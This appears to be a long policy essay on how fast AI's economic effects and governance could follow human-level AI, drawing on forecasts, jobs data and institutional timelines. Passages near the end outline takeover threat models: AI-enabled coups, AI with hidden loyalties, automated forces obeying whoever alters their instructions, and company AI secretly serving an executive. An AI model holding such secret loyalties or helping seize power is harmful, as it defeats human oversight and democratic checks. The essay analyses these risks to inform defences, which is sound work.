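Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

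Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, and AI did it in 2026. Todd had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

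Todd gives two reasons for his missed forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated equal percentage-point gains on a benchmark as equal amounts of progress.

This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume progress will soon return to its old pace, but it is much weaker evidence about the length of the interval. Todd scored forecasts of benchmarks, revenue and AI use, whereas nobody can score a forecast of the time from human-level AI to superintelligence until both have arrived. The forecasts of mathematics scores were too cautious, which could mean that the interval will start early, that it will be short, or only that mathematics is unusually easy for AI to learn.

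Forecasters have also predicted advances in AI too early. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI by 2010. Forecasts of AI's effects on the economy have been more accurate than forecasts of its abilities. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and he finds that there hasn't been one.

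## Why the economy may change years after the technology does

Slow adoption could also put years between human-level and transformative AI. Even if AI went from human level to superintelligence within months, firms and governments might need years to trust it, pay for it and reorganise around it.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, describes three stages. AI first gains an ability, then organisations put it to everyday use, and only after that do productivity, jobs or national security change measurably. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

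AI researchers seem to expect a long delay. In a 2023 survey, their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year difference probably comes from the wording of the questions, since few people have a detailed theory of what would delay automation for that long.

### The steps from a working model to a changed economy

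Suppose an insurer wants AI to settle its claims. Several steps remain after a model does well in a demonstration, and AI could speed up some of them much more than others.

| Step | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Finding and fixing errors | Collecting enough real cases to show that errors are rare |
| Cost | Making models cheaper to run | Building chip factories and power plants |
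| Integration | Connecting old software and records | Deciding which teams lose staff or budgets |
| Liability and regulation | Drafting applications and safety evidence | Trials, hearings, lawsuits and votes |
| Physical equipment | Designing machines and planning construction | Making, delivering and installing them |

Reliability is harder to achieve than it looks because errors add up. If settling a claim takes 20 separate decisions and the AI gets each one right 99% of the time, it gets only 82% of claims entirely right. At 99.9%, it gets 98% right. Until the AI is reliable enough, the insurer could have people check every claim. But if a claim takes 30 minutes to settle by hand and 10 minutes to check, the same staff can handle only three times as many claims, however fast the AI is.

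As AI speeds up the other steps, the slowest one soon takes up most of the total time. Say the insurer needs a year to make the AI reliable, then a year to integrate it, then two years to get a regulator's approval. If AI makes the first two steps ten times as fast, the total falls from four years to about 26 months. Making them a hundred times as fast saves only about two more months. If the regulator could start its review on the first day, the total would fall to two years without help from AI.

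### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow change in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI with electricity and expect AI's economic effects to be profound but to take decades.

Their argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. In a later guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they explain that AI brings benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when a company develops it. Many of the limits on deployment lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They distinguish four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, users learn to work with them, and organisations and laws adapt. The last stage is the least predictable because it requires many people to agree. Air traffic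 control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

Factory electrification shows why adaptation matters. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through a system of shafts and belts. Many owners at first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, which gained them little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own small motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. Newport notes in *On the Dynamo and Email*, a summary of a classic paper by the economist Paul David, that this change took decades. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. An office that gives everyone a chatbot but keeps its old procedures may likewise gain little.

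Narayanan and Kapoor also think people misread the figures on AI use. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan reports that 40% of American adults use generative AI, but during only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. These figures are from 2025 or earlier, and AI companies' revenue has grown several-fold since. The figures still show that the number of users is a poor measure of how much work has changed.

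AI can also make a task much faster without producing more of what people want. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write twice as many documents, the judge has more to read and neither side is closer to a verdict. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of arms race in legal services and scientific research.

### Software as a test case

Software should be one of the easiest industries for AI to change. AI is especially good at programming, developers have adopted it quickly, and few regulations limit its use. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, describe the work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Engineers decide what to build, write the code, then test it and take responsibility for the result. AI has reduced the work of writing code far more than the work of the other two stages.

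A study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub found that with AI agents, they wrote eight times as many lines of code but published only 30% more releases. If all parts of the work are needed in fixed proportions, this implies that writing code made up about 26% of the work behind a release before AI agents. That share is plausible, since earlier studies found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. Under the same assumption, even if writing code took no work at all, developers would publish only 36% more releases than they did before AI agents.

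The result is less decisive if releases have become larger, because a release with twice as many features still counts as one. People also do much of the checking because today's AI is unreliable, so better AI could reduce that work too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will move on to higher-level decisions as AI takes over the simpler ones, and that societies can choose to keep people accountable by law. Their forecast is therefore partly a prediction about political choices, and companies under weaker rules might choose differently.

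They concede that their whole thesis could be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement arrives, which they don't think has happened. In an August 2026 essay listed in *at a glance*, they conclude from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes another consequence of their view. If AI has to learn from real use, each round of progress must wait until people have deployed the last one, so slow diffusion would slow the technology itself.

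The argument applies much better to economic effects than to misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, point out that an attacker doesn't have to go through slow organisational adoption to cause harm. A hospital may need years to bring AI into its wards, but a criminal can use a capable model to attack the hospital's computers as soon as one is available. Kapoor and Narayanan propose stronger defences throughout society because slow diffusion gives little protection against misuse.

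### AI workers that companies can copy

Unlike an electric motor, human-level AI could do much of the work of redesigning a workplace around itself, because planning a reorganisation is a cognitive task. Sarma and colleagues describe the view that highly capable AI would adapt to each organisation, solve its own deployment problems and learn on the job. A company might then need to change no more than when it hires a remote contractor, who reads the manuals, uses the existing software and asks colleagues when something is unclear.

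An AI can be copied, which makes the difference larger. If a claims handler needs three months of training, an insurer that hires a thousand of them spends 250 person-years on training. An AI has to learn the job only once, because every copy starts out trained.

New companies might also speed up the change. A new insurer built around AI, for example, would have no old procedures to replace. If it began with 1% of the market, it would pass 50% in less than six years by doubling its share every year, or in less than four by tripling it. Both times are much shorter than electrification took, but longer than many forecasts of the time from human-level AI to superintelligence.

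This reply works best for AI that can do a whole job. If AI can do only 60% of a job, a company has to divide the work, hand cases back and forth and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Reorganisation of this kind delayed the switch to electric power in factories. The need to reorganise could shrink quite suddenly as AI approaches human level, in which case slow adoption of today's AI would be a poor guide to how quickly later AI is adopted. But an AI that could do all of a doctor's cognitive work would still need a licence to practise, permission to see patients' records and somebody to build the equipment.

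AI may also change the economy faster than electrification did. According to an IMF article (2025), the productivity gains from computing were larger and came faster than the early gains from steam, which suggests that societies have become better at using new technology. Even so, economists spent much of the late 20th century wondering why computers had done so little for productivity.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, ask whether generative AI will be a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth while people were adopting it, and then the effect faded. A technology like that might add about one percentage point to annual growth for a decade, raising output by about 10%, and add nothing to growth afterwards. The dynamo kept leading to further inventions, and the microscope made research more productive. By September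 2025 they had found only "green shoots" of an effect on productivity. AI that could do scientific research would be a microscope, and it could shorten the later steps of its own diffusion, for instance by designing cheaper robots.

### What has happened to jobs

Studies of AI's effect on employment usually compare occupations by their "exposure", meaning how many of their tasks AI could do or help with. This helps separate AI's effect from other reasons companies may hire fewer young people, such as high interest rates. If hiring fell 12% in exposed jobs and 9% in the rest, AI could explain only about three percentage points of the fall in exposed jobs.

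Three such studies from 2026 reached different results:

| Country | Result for young people | Wider result |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs is 19% below that of their peers | No widespread displacement |
| France | Permanent hiring has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022 | No discernible fall in total headcount |
| Canada | Hiring has also fallen in jobs with little exposure | No broad evidence that AI has substantially cut hiring |

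The American figure comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), and the French one from the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026). Head Topics reported the Canadian study, by Statistics Canada, in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). The Canadian result is a reason not to blame AI for every bad year for graduates, because it makes a common cause, such as a weak economy, more plausible for part of the decline. It doesn't refute the other two studies, since both found a larger effect where exposure to AI was higher.

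Any effect would plausibly appear first among young people, because companies find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss experienced staff. Dismissals are expensive and lose the knowledge a company needs to use AI well. If 15% of employees leave each year and the company replaces none of them, its staff shrinks by 39% in three years without any layoffs. Official layoff counts could therefore miss a very large change.

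Companies in New York have so far attributed almost no mass layoffs to AI in official filings. In March 2025, the state began asking companies that file notice of mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. More than 160 companies filed in the first year, and none said it was. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had, for layoffs affecting 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers covered by all the filings. Companies may prefer not to report AI as a cause, but many have an incentive to blame AI publicly. In one survey, 59% of American hiring managers admitted that they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than financial trouble.

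Employment in the most exposed professions has not collapsed. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research by Federal Reserve economists, who found that the number of American software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. After three years, that difference leaves about 9% fewer jobs than there would otherwise be. The study excludes the self-employed, so some of the missing engineers may have started their own businesses.

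Some companies have cut jobs before the technology was ready. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives around the world, 21% had made large cuts in headcount in anticipation of AI, and another 39% had made smaller ones. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use. Expectations alone can therefore affect jobs, and economic disruption could come before the AI capabilities that were expected to cause it.

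### Why the productivity figures settle so little

Companies' own reports of AI's benefits are not very reliable. In METR's randomised trial of early-2025 tools, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools are far better now, but the trial is still a good reason to prefer measured output to surveys. In an earlier experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities and substantially worse work on a task outside them. The average effect in a company therefore depends on how well its staff can tell which tasks are within the AI's abilities.

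National statistics can also understate a new technology's early effects, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. A company that adopts a major technology first spends money and staff time on retraining, new software and new procedures. Most of that investment doesn't count as output, so measured productivity can stagnate or fall before it rises. Productivity figures from the early years therefore may not show whether a technology will transform the economy.

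Revenue is a rough measure of how far AI is from transforming the economy. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $100 billion a year, which is about 0.1% of world output and 1% of the $10 trillion in Davidson's 20% scenario. If revenue tripled every year, it would reach $10 trillion in a little over four years. Revenue leaves out the part of AI's value that customers keep, so AI could reach Davidson's figure somewhat earlier.

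### Electricity and chips

Even if every company wanted to use AI, running it would still take data centres and electricity. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026), the International Energy Agency expects data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026) puts the 2025 total at about 485 terawatt-hours.

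On these figures, AI facilities would use about 390 terawatt-hours a year more in 2030 than in 2025, which is 44 gigawatts of continuous power. How many workers that could replace depends on how much power an AI needs to do one professional's job, which is unknown. If it needs one kilowatt, the extra power would run 44 million copies around the clock, and they would work as many hours as about 210 million full-time employees. If it needs ten kilowatts, the equivalent would be 21 million employees, in a world with roughly 3.5 billion workers.

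Better software could close the gap between those two cases. Tadepalli estimated that efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate a tenfold improvement takes about two and a half years. An intelligence explosion would make it much quicker, so electricity limits a fast takeoff less than the projections imply.

New capacity takes longer because of delays in connecting data centres to the grid and shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging (the stage of manufacturing that joins processors to memory), according to the agency's outlook. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and developers will not build all of them. AI could help plan a power line or design a transformer, but somebody still has to get permission for the line and manufacture the transformer.

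These shortages would hold back the economy more than they would hold back the laboratories. A company could run a superintelligence for its own research on its existing data centres, but supplying it to hospitals, banks and ministries around the world would take far more chips.

### When laboratories get there first

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI has only modest effects on the world until a breakthrough in AI research sets off rapid self-improvement. Governments, courts and companies then face superintelligence while still organised much as they are today.

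*Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay by Cotra on Planned Obsolescence, describes how a fast takeoff would look from outside the AI laboratories. She measures the speed of progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft, in years of progress at the old human pace. She imagines that AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in these fields by 2028. On the fast view, physical technology hardly speeds up while AI improves itself inside the laboratories, then makes centuries' worth of progress within months or less.

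Cotra thinks many people who expect AGI soon but don't worry much about it hold a third view, that automating science would speed up research modestly or merely keep it from slowing. So two people who agree that AGI will arrive in 2028 can disagree completely about what a government should do in 2027.

### When weaker AI changes society first

In Forethought's "turbocharged economy", the economy changes before any intelligence explosion, which may never come. Useful AI that still needs people spreads through many industries, growth and research speed up, and large numbers of workers lose their jobs. Similarly, in Cotra's slow view, AI can't improve itself quickly until machines also build the chips, robots and power plants it needs, so outsiders see faster physical progress before AI can do all of science. Even in this slower case, she expects the world to become unrecognisable within years.

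By the time human-level AI arrived on this path, governments would have experience with AI agents and might be richer and more willing to pay for safety. They might also face mass unemployment, new concentrations of wealth and voters who had already turned against AI.

In Forethought's third path, "epistemics first", AI first changes how people find information and make decisions. It becomes part of search, social media and official advice, and either helps people foresee problems and coordinate or misleads them on a large scale. This early change might barely show up in GDP, but it would affect how well institutions handled later changes.

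Forethought argued in December 2025 that the silent path gets too much attention, because technology seldom advances in large jumps and AI already seemed nearly good enough to change society in important ways. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, with no visible effect on the wider economy, which makes the silent path somewhat more plausible. But leading AI companies also earn far more from customers than they did in December 2025, as one would expect if AI were spreading through the economy first.

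### What outsiders could see

Whether ability and social change move together is one of the main disputes that Sarma and colleagues identify. People who expect a gradual takeoff generally think that each improvement will reach the market before the next one, while those who expect a rapid takeoff think the laboratories could pull far ahead. The two cases should leave different traces:

| What to look at | Laboratories first | Weaker AI changes society first |
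|---|---|---|
| Best internal AI compared with the best on sale | Far ahead, and pulling away | Slightly ahead |
| Companies' use of chips | Increasingly for their own research | Mostly for customers |
| AI revenue | Grows more slowly than computing power | Grows along with it |
| Hiring and productivity | Little change until very late | Clear change years before superintelligence |
| Physical technology | Ordinary progress, then an extreme jump | Gradual acceleration |

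The first two rows are the most useful early warnings, but companies hold the data. An outsider could estimate how a company uses its chips from its electricity consumption and sales. If its power use tripled while its sales levelled off, it would probably be running more AI for itself, although it might instead have built too many data centres.

Productivity statistics are public but hard to interpret. Narayanan and Kapoor expect productivity to stay flat for years, but it would also be flat in the months before a silent intelligence explosion. A labour ministry can reasonably wait for changes in hiring before it expands retraining, because the harm it wants to prevent comes through the job market. An agency that guards against cyberattacks or biological weapons has to base its decisions on what AI can do, because those dangers don't depend on how many companies have adopted it.

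## Whether institutions can decide fast enough

Even an agency that knows exactly what AI can do may be unable to act in time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine that the discoveries, inventions and political upheavals of 1925 to 2025 had happened in ten years. People would have walked on the moon by mid-1929. About 200 days would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

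People and their institutions would mostly have kept their old speed. If they had also thought, argued and voted ten times as fast, the same history would just have taken less time. In an equivalent version of the thought experiment, the century takes its full hundred years, but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Short procedural delays then become serious. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the American drug regulator had to announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and its meeting on the Pfizer vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. At ten times the pace, that delay would have mattered as much as one of almost ten months.

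Suppose the interval from human-level AI to superintelligence lasts three years. The argument that institutions would be too slow has three premises:

1. The interval will contain several decisions that are hard to reverse.
2. Ordinary procedures take longer than the interval.
3. Institutions can't leave all of these decisions to later, wiser AI.

If all three are true, institutions have to prepare beforehand or find a way to gain time.

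### Decisions that are hard to reverse

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the ten years after AI reaches human level would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress. In their simplest model, this takes about 1,000 times as much research effort, which they raise to 10,000 to allow for delays caused by experiments and equipment. They expect AI's research capability to grow at least ten-billion-fold over the decade, even if companies stop adding chips. That is far more than the model requires, but the surplus consists entirely of extra thinking, so a century of progress could take much longer than ten years if laboratories can't keep up.

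However, the argument would still hold with far less than a century of progress if even a few decisions were important and permanent. One test of permanence is whether the people who might later want to reverse a decision would still have the power to do so. A parliament can repeal a tax on data centres or a licence for AI doctors, because neither prevents voters from electing a different parliament. But a leader whose police and soldiers are machines that obey only him could prevent the election.

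The three years might contain few such decisions if AI became superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it was good at everything else. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* allows for this. Automated security forces are the hardest case to dismiss, because a government could start building them with AI well below superintelligence.

### From eight days to 13 years

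The European Union's AI Act is the best-known attempt to write detailed rules for AI. Its dates in the table below come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, except those for a later amendment that delayed some of the rules. The amendment was proposed in November 2025, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. For comparison, the table also includes two American rescue laws and the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

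| Decision | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pandemic relief | Senate bill, 19 March 2020 | Signed, 27 March 2020 | 8 days |
| US bank rescue | Treasury draft, 20 September 2008 | Signed, 3 October 2008 | 13 days |
| Delay to the EU AI Act | Proposal, November 2025 | In force, 27 July 2026 | 8 months |
| EU AI Act | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | In force, 1 August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
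| The Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | Apply from 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | First talks | Agreement to start work on rules, November 2026 | 13 years |

METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 131 days. At that rate, it grows by 4% in eight days, 3.6-fold in eight months and more than 500-fold in three years and three months. Governments had to adapt the EU's AI Act to such a change while they were still negotiating it. The European Commission proposed the Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Council agreed on its position six days after the release.

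In its *AI Act implementation timeline* (June 2025), the European Parliamentary Research Service expected the Act to take at least three years from publication to apply in full. An amendment has since delayed the rules for high-risk AI inside products, such as medical devices, until August 2028, four years after the Act entered into force. The amendment took effect six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

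The UN talks took longest, largely because powerful countries disagreed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the talks ended in November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without a commitment to binding rules. Brazil's ambassador complained that diplomats are very slow, but quicker meetings wouldn't have removed Russia's objection to binding rules. About 100 countries already wanted such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The talks took place under a convention whose 128 member countries can each block a decision. If each country independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, all 128 would accept it only 28% of the time.

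The American laws show that a legislature can also act within days. In 2008 the House of Representatives rejected the bank rescue, share prices plunged, and the House passed a revised version four days later. In 2008 and 2020 the danger was obvious, and the laws mainly gave money and discretion to existing agencies. Congress did not have to define a new technology or create a system of inspections in either case.

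Institutions can therefore do some things within three years. They can spend money and grant powers very quickly, but they are much slower to write detailed duties, and slower still to reach agreements between rivals. Emergency laws also tend to follow the emergency. Congress could help banks after the panic had begun, but no relief bill would undo a seizure of power or bring a stolen AI model back under control.

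### What can wait for better AI

Some problems can be left until more capable AI can help solve them. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, there is little point in hiring thousands more people now to search for drugs by hand. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this, and they see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology yet. But other problems may arrive before the AI that could solve them. For example, somebody could use AI of intermediate ability to take over a government or an AI company, and would then control the superintelligence that others had hoped to rely on for help.

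Other preparations take years, no matter how good the advice is. Replacing an official mid-term takes time, as does teaching ministers enough to judge what an AI tells them.

Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two rival countries each have a 50% chance of reaching superintelligence first, and the winner gains control of all the world's resources. If each country values a share *s* of those resources at √*s*, because the first gains matter most, an even split is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, to each. Racing gives each a 50% chance of full control, which is worth only 0.5, so both should agree to share. Once one country has won, it has no reason to trade full control, worth 1, for an even split worth 0.71.

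The bargain works only if the winner would keep its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such promises are very hard to make credible. If neither country would believe the other, they lose nothing by waiting, and later AI might help make the promises credible, for example by checking that both sides comply. Still, the possibility of an early bargain is a good reason to work on verification before the race has a clear leader.

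### Using AI to speed up government

AI could speed up governments as well as laboratories. This should work well in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders both operate through software. It would work less well against a pandemic. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and administer them.

Lawmaking falls somewhere in between. The Council took nineteen and a half months to agree on its position on the AI Act, and another year to reach a deal with the European Parliament. Final approval and entry into force took nearly eight months more. If AI had cut those last eight months to one, the whole process would have taken about 32 months instead of 39. Shortening it further would have required faster bargaining.

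AI might also help with negotiating agreements. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI delegates that exchange confidential information, report only the deal they reach, and forget the rest. This could reveal compromises that human negotiators miss because each is afraid to disclose a weak position. Ministers would still have to accept the deal and defend it to voters.

Officials can benefit from AI only if they are allowed to use it. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the most powerful publicly available models in March 2025. Changing security and purchasing rules takes time, so governments would have to do it before the interval begins, and the changes would be worthwhile even if a takeoff never came.

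Speeding up government with AI may also weaken Congress's ability to check the president. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* argues that AI will tend to strengthen the executive, which can act under a single leader and has more tasks to automate. Congress has hundreds of members who seldom act together, even to defend their own powers. If AI made the president's staff ten times as fast but congressional committees only twice as fast, the committees could check a much smaller share of the staff's work.

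### Warnings, and rules that come too early

A staged takeoff should give governments several warnings, because each milestone shows that the next may be close. But each step may look modest by itself, and officials may keep putting off a decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. It would be hard to tell when AI had reached that point. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research work rests on ratings from the company's own models, and a company would have a strong reason to dispute the figure if crossing 50% brought new restrictions.

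Rules made early can also lock in mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Developers have since learned to improve results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers. A model could therefore become more dangerous without crossing the threshold.

The mistake in that example is in a technical threshold. Other preparations stay useful for longer, such as hiring experts, securing access to companies' internal data and deciding who takes charge in an emergency. An agency that has done this can revise a bad threshold in weeks, whereas one that waited to get the threshold right would still have to recruit its staff. Governments have more reason to be cautious about early rules that give some group a reason to defend them, such as a licensing system that protects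 today's leading companies from competitors.

### Legislatures

A three-year interval that began at a random point in a fixed five-year parliamentary term would have a 40% chance of ending before the next election. In that case, voters might never get to judge how their representatives had handled it. A parliament that needed three years for each major law would pass at most one in that time.

The quickest remedy would be for the legislature to set the aim and delegate writing and updating the details to an agency. In 2008, for example, the Treasury asked Congress for money to buy troubled mortgage assets, but within two weeks of the rescue law's passage it announced that it would buy shares in banks instead. It could do so because Congress had written the law broadly. American courts might object to a similar approach to AI. Since 2024 they have not had to accept an agency's reasonable reading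 of an unclear statute, so Congress would have to state plainly what the agency may change.

Delegation also gives the executive powers that it may not want to return. The purchasing powers in the 2008 law expired after two years at most, but the authorisation for military force that Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had no end date. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) notes that the authorisation was still in effect more than two decades later, and that more than 40 national emergencies remain formally in force.

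Expiry dates would have to come soon to make a difference. A law that lapses after a year would come up for renewal at least twice in a three-year interval, while one that lapses after five years might not come up at all. But a divided legislature might let a safeguard lapse when it was most needed. Legislators could reduce that risk by giving parts of a law different expiry dates, so that an agency's emergency powers end after a year but companies' duty to report continues.

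### Executives

Governments have always depended on many people to carry out orders. Soldiers, tax inspectors and clerks can object, delay or tell a journalist. In the United States, the law protects civil servants who refuse illegal orders, and a later administration might prosecute those who comply. The *Lawfare* essay warns that AI agents would by default have none of these reasons to resist. Developers would build them to obey and to keep government secrets.

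Automation could make an illegal programme much less likely to be exposed even if some people remained. According to Rozenshtein, an American military programme for analysing video lets 20 people do work that once took 2,000. Suppose a programme of that size were illegal, and each person independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one would do so is 86% with 2,000 people and 2% with 20. It might also be easier to select 20 loyal people than 2,000.

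The need for large staffs also limits how strictly governments can enforce their laws. A country may have thousands of rules and only enough inspectors to enforce the serious ones. Legislators often set harsh penalties on the assumption that enforcement will be limited. If AI detects every violation, the executive could punish far more people than legislators expected, without needing a new law.

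In an extreme case, a few people could take over the state. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the most likely to try. It identifies three sources of risk: an AI workforce loyal to one leader, AI with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and exclusive access to AI that is better than top experts at skills such as strategy and hacking. An established democracy would not necessarily be safe, because its safeguards depend partly on officials refusing to take part.

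Losing human discretion can sometimes help, because officials also block lawful policies, apply rules unevenly and take bribes. The *Lawfare* essay's co-authors disagree about how large a role AI should have in government. Developers could train official AI to refuse illegal orders, but somebody must decide in advance what it should do when the law is unclear. An AI that too readily refuses presidential orders that may be unconstitutional could paralyse an elected government, while one that refuses only in flagrant cases might help to overthrow the constitution. Slow adoption may give governments some time to settle this, but they would have to do so before AI is running their most sensitive work.

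### Courts

Courts usually act after somebody brings a case, and they can stop only what hasn't happened yet. If an agency unlawfully decided to revoke 100,000 work permits, 200 officials each processing ten a day would need 50 working days. A judge who halted the programme after ten working days would save 80,000 permits. If AI revoked them all on the first afternoon, the same ruling would come too late to save any.

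The permit holders could still sue afterwards, but compensation is harder to obtain, particularly from the federal government, and may arrive after they have lost their jobs or left the country. Giving judges AI assistants would help less than a mandatory delay, because even a one-day hearing would be too late. If no revocation could take effect for ten days, the court would have the time that slow paperwork used to provide. Agencies could also build their systems to stop automatically when a court orders it.

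National security cases would be harder. American judges generally defer to the president in emergencies, although the Supreme Court has sometimes refused to. Rozenshtein expects AI to make meaningful review more difficult, because judges would have to assess a system that its own designers can't fully explain, used in a programme whose details are secret. He also worries that frequent AI-enabled attacks could make emergencies almost permanent. Courts could then apply their most lenient standard to decisions that once counted as ordinary government.

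### Armed forces

A short interval makes a military lead more valuable. If one country is six months ahead and research then runs at four times its old speed, the lead equals two years of ordinary progress. Its rival may see a last chance to act before the gap becomes decisive. Part of Germany's leadership reasoned this way in 1914, preferring an early war because it expected Russia to become stronger.

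The lead may be less useful than it looks. A better drone design gives no military advantage until factories have built enough of the drones, and rivals may copy or steal the software in the meantime. Cyberwar is the main exception to this delay, because a country can use a new attack as soon as its AI has written it. Some advances also favour defence and could make an attack less tempting.

Speed also limits commanders' control. AI-controlled F-16s have already fought mock battles against human pilots, and some cyber operations finish in milliseconds. A commander can set the rules for such systems but can't approve each action, so armed forces would have to settle most questions of law and restraint when they design the systems. They might want limits that no commander could easily override, but an enemy that learned those limits could exploit them.

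Automated forces would also matter at home. A president who orders troops to fire on demonstrators needs soldiers who are willing to do it, whereas machines would do whatever their designers and commanders had arranged. Anyone who secretly altered their instructions, whether a foreign hacker or an engineer at the manufacturer, could take control of an army without recruiting any soldiers. A rule that separate institutions must approve domestic use would help only if the machines were designed to enforce it.

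### Boards of AI companies

Boards often meet about once a quarter. METR estimates that AI progress at Anthropic is now about twice as fast as it used to be, so about six months of progress at the old pace happens between meetings. At four times the old pace, a year's worth would. Directors could approve a plan to use a new model inside the company and find at their next meeting that a newer one had already replaced it.

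More frequent meetings would solve only part of the problem, because directors learn most of what they know from the managers they supervise. Directors need to know how much research the company's AI is doing, which systems can change the training of their successors, and who can give those systems instructions. They also need some way to check the answers, because they couldn't trust a summary written by the company's AI if an executive had secretly arranged for it to serve him.

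So far, employees have been an important check. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The episode showed that a board can act quickly, but that its formal right to dismiss someone is of little use if the company can't function afterwards.

The staff's power would shrink as AI took over the research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect machine-learning researchers to lose most of their influence at that point, and suggest that the researchers agree soon on what they would refuse to do. Once staff had less influence, a board might find it easier to dismiss a chief executive against their wishes. But a chief executive who controlled the AI could also ignore staff who objected to something dangerous, and might be able to ignore the board.

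### Why Leicht thinks this is the most dangerous time

In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht argues that governments will face their most important choices about AI between human-level AI and superintelligence, when they are least able to make them well. He thinks policy can still strongly affect how superintelligence turns out, because training it will probably take large, power-hungry data centres that are hard to hide. A capable state could therefore decide whether companies, governments, an international body or no one may build it.

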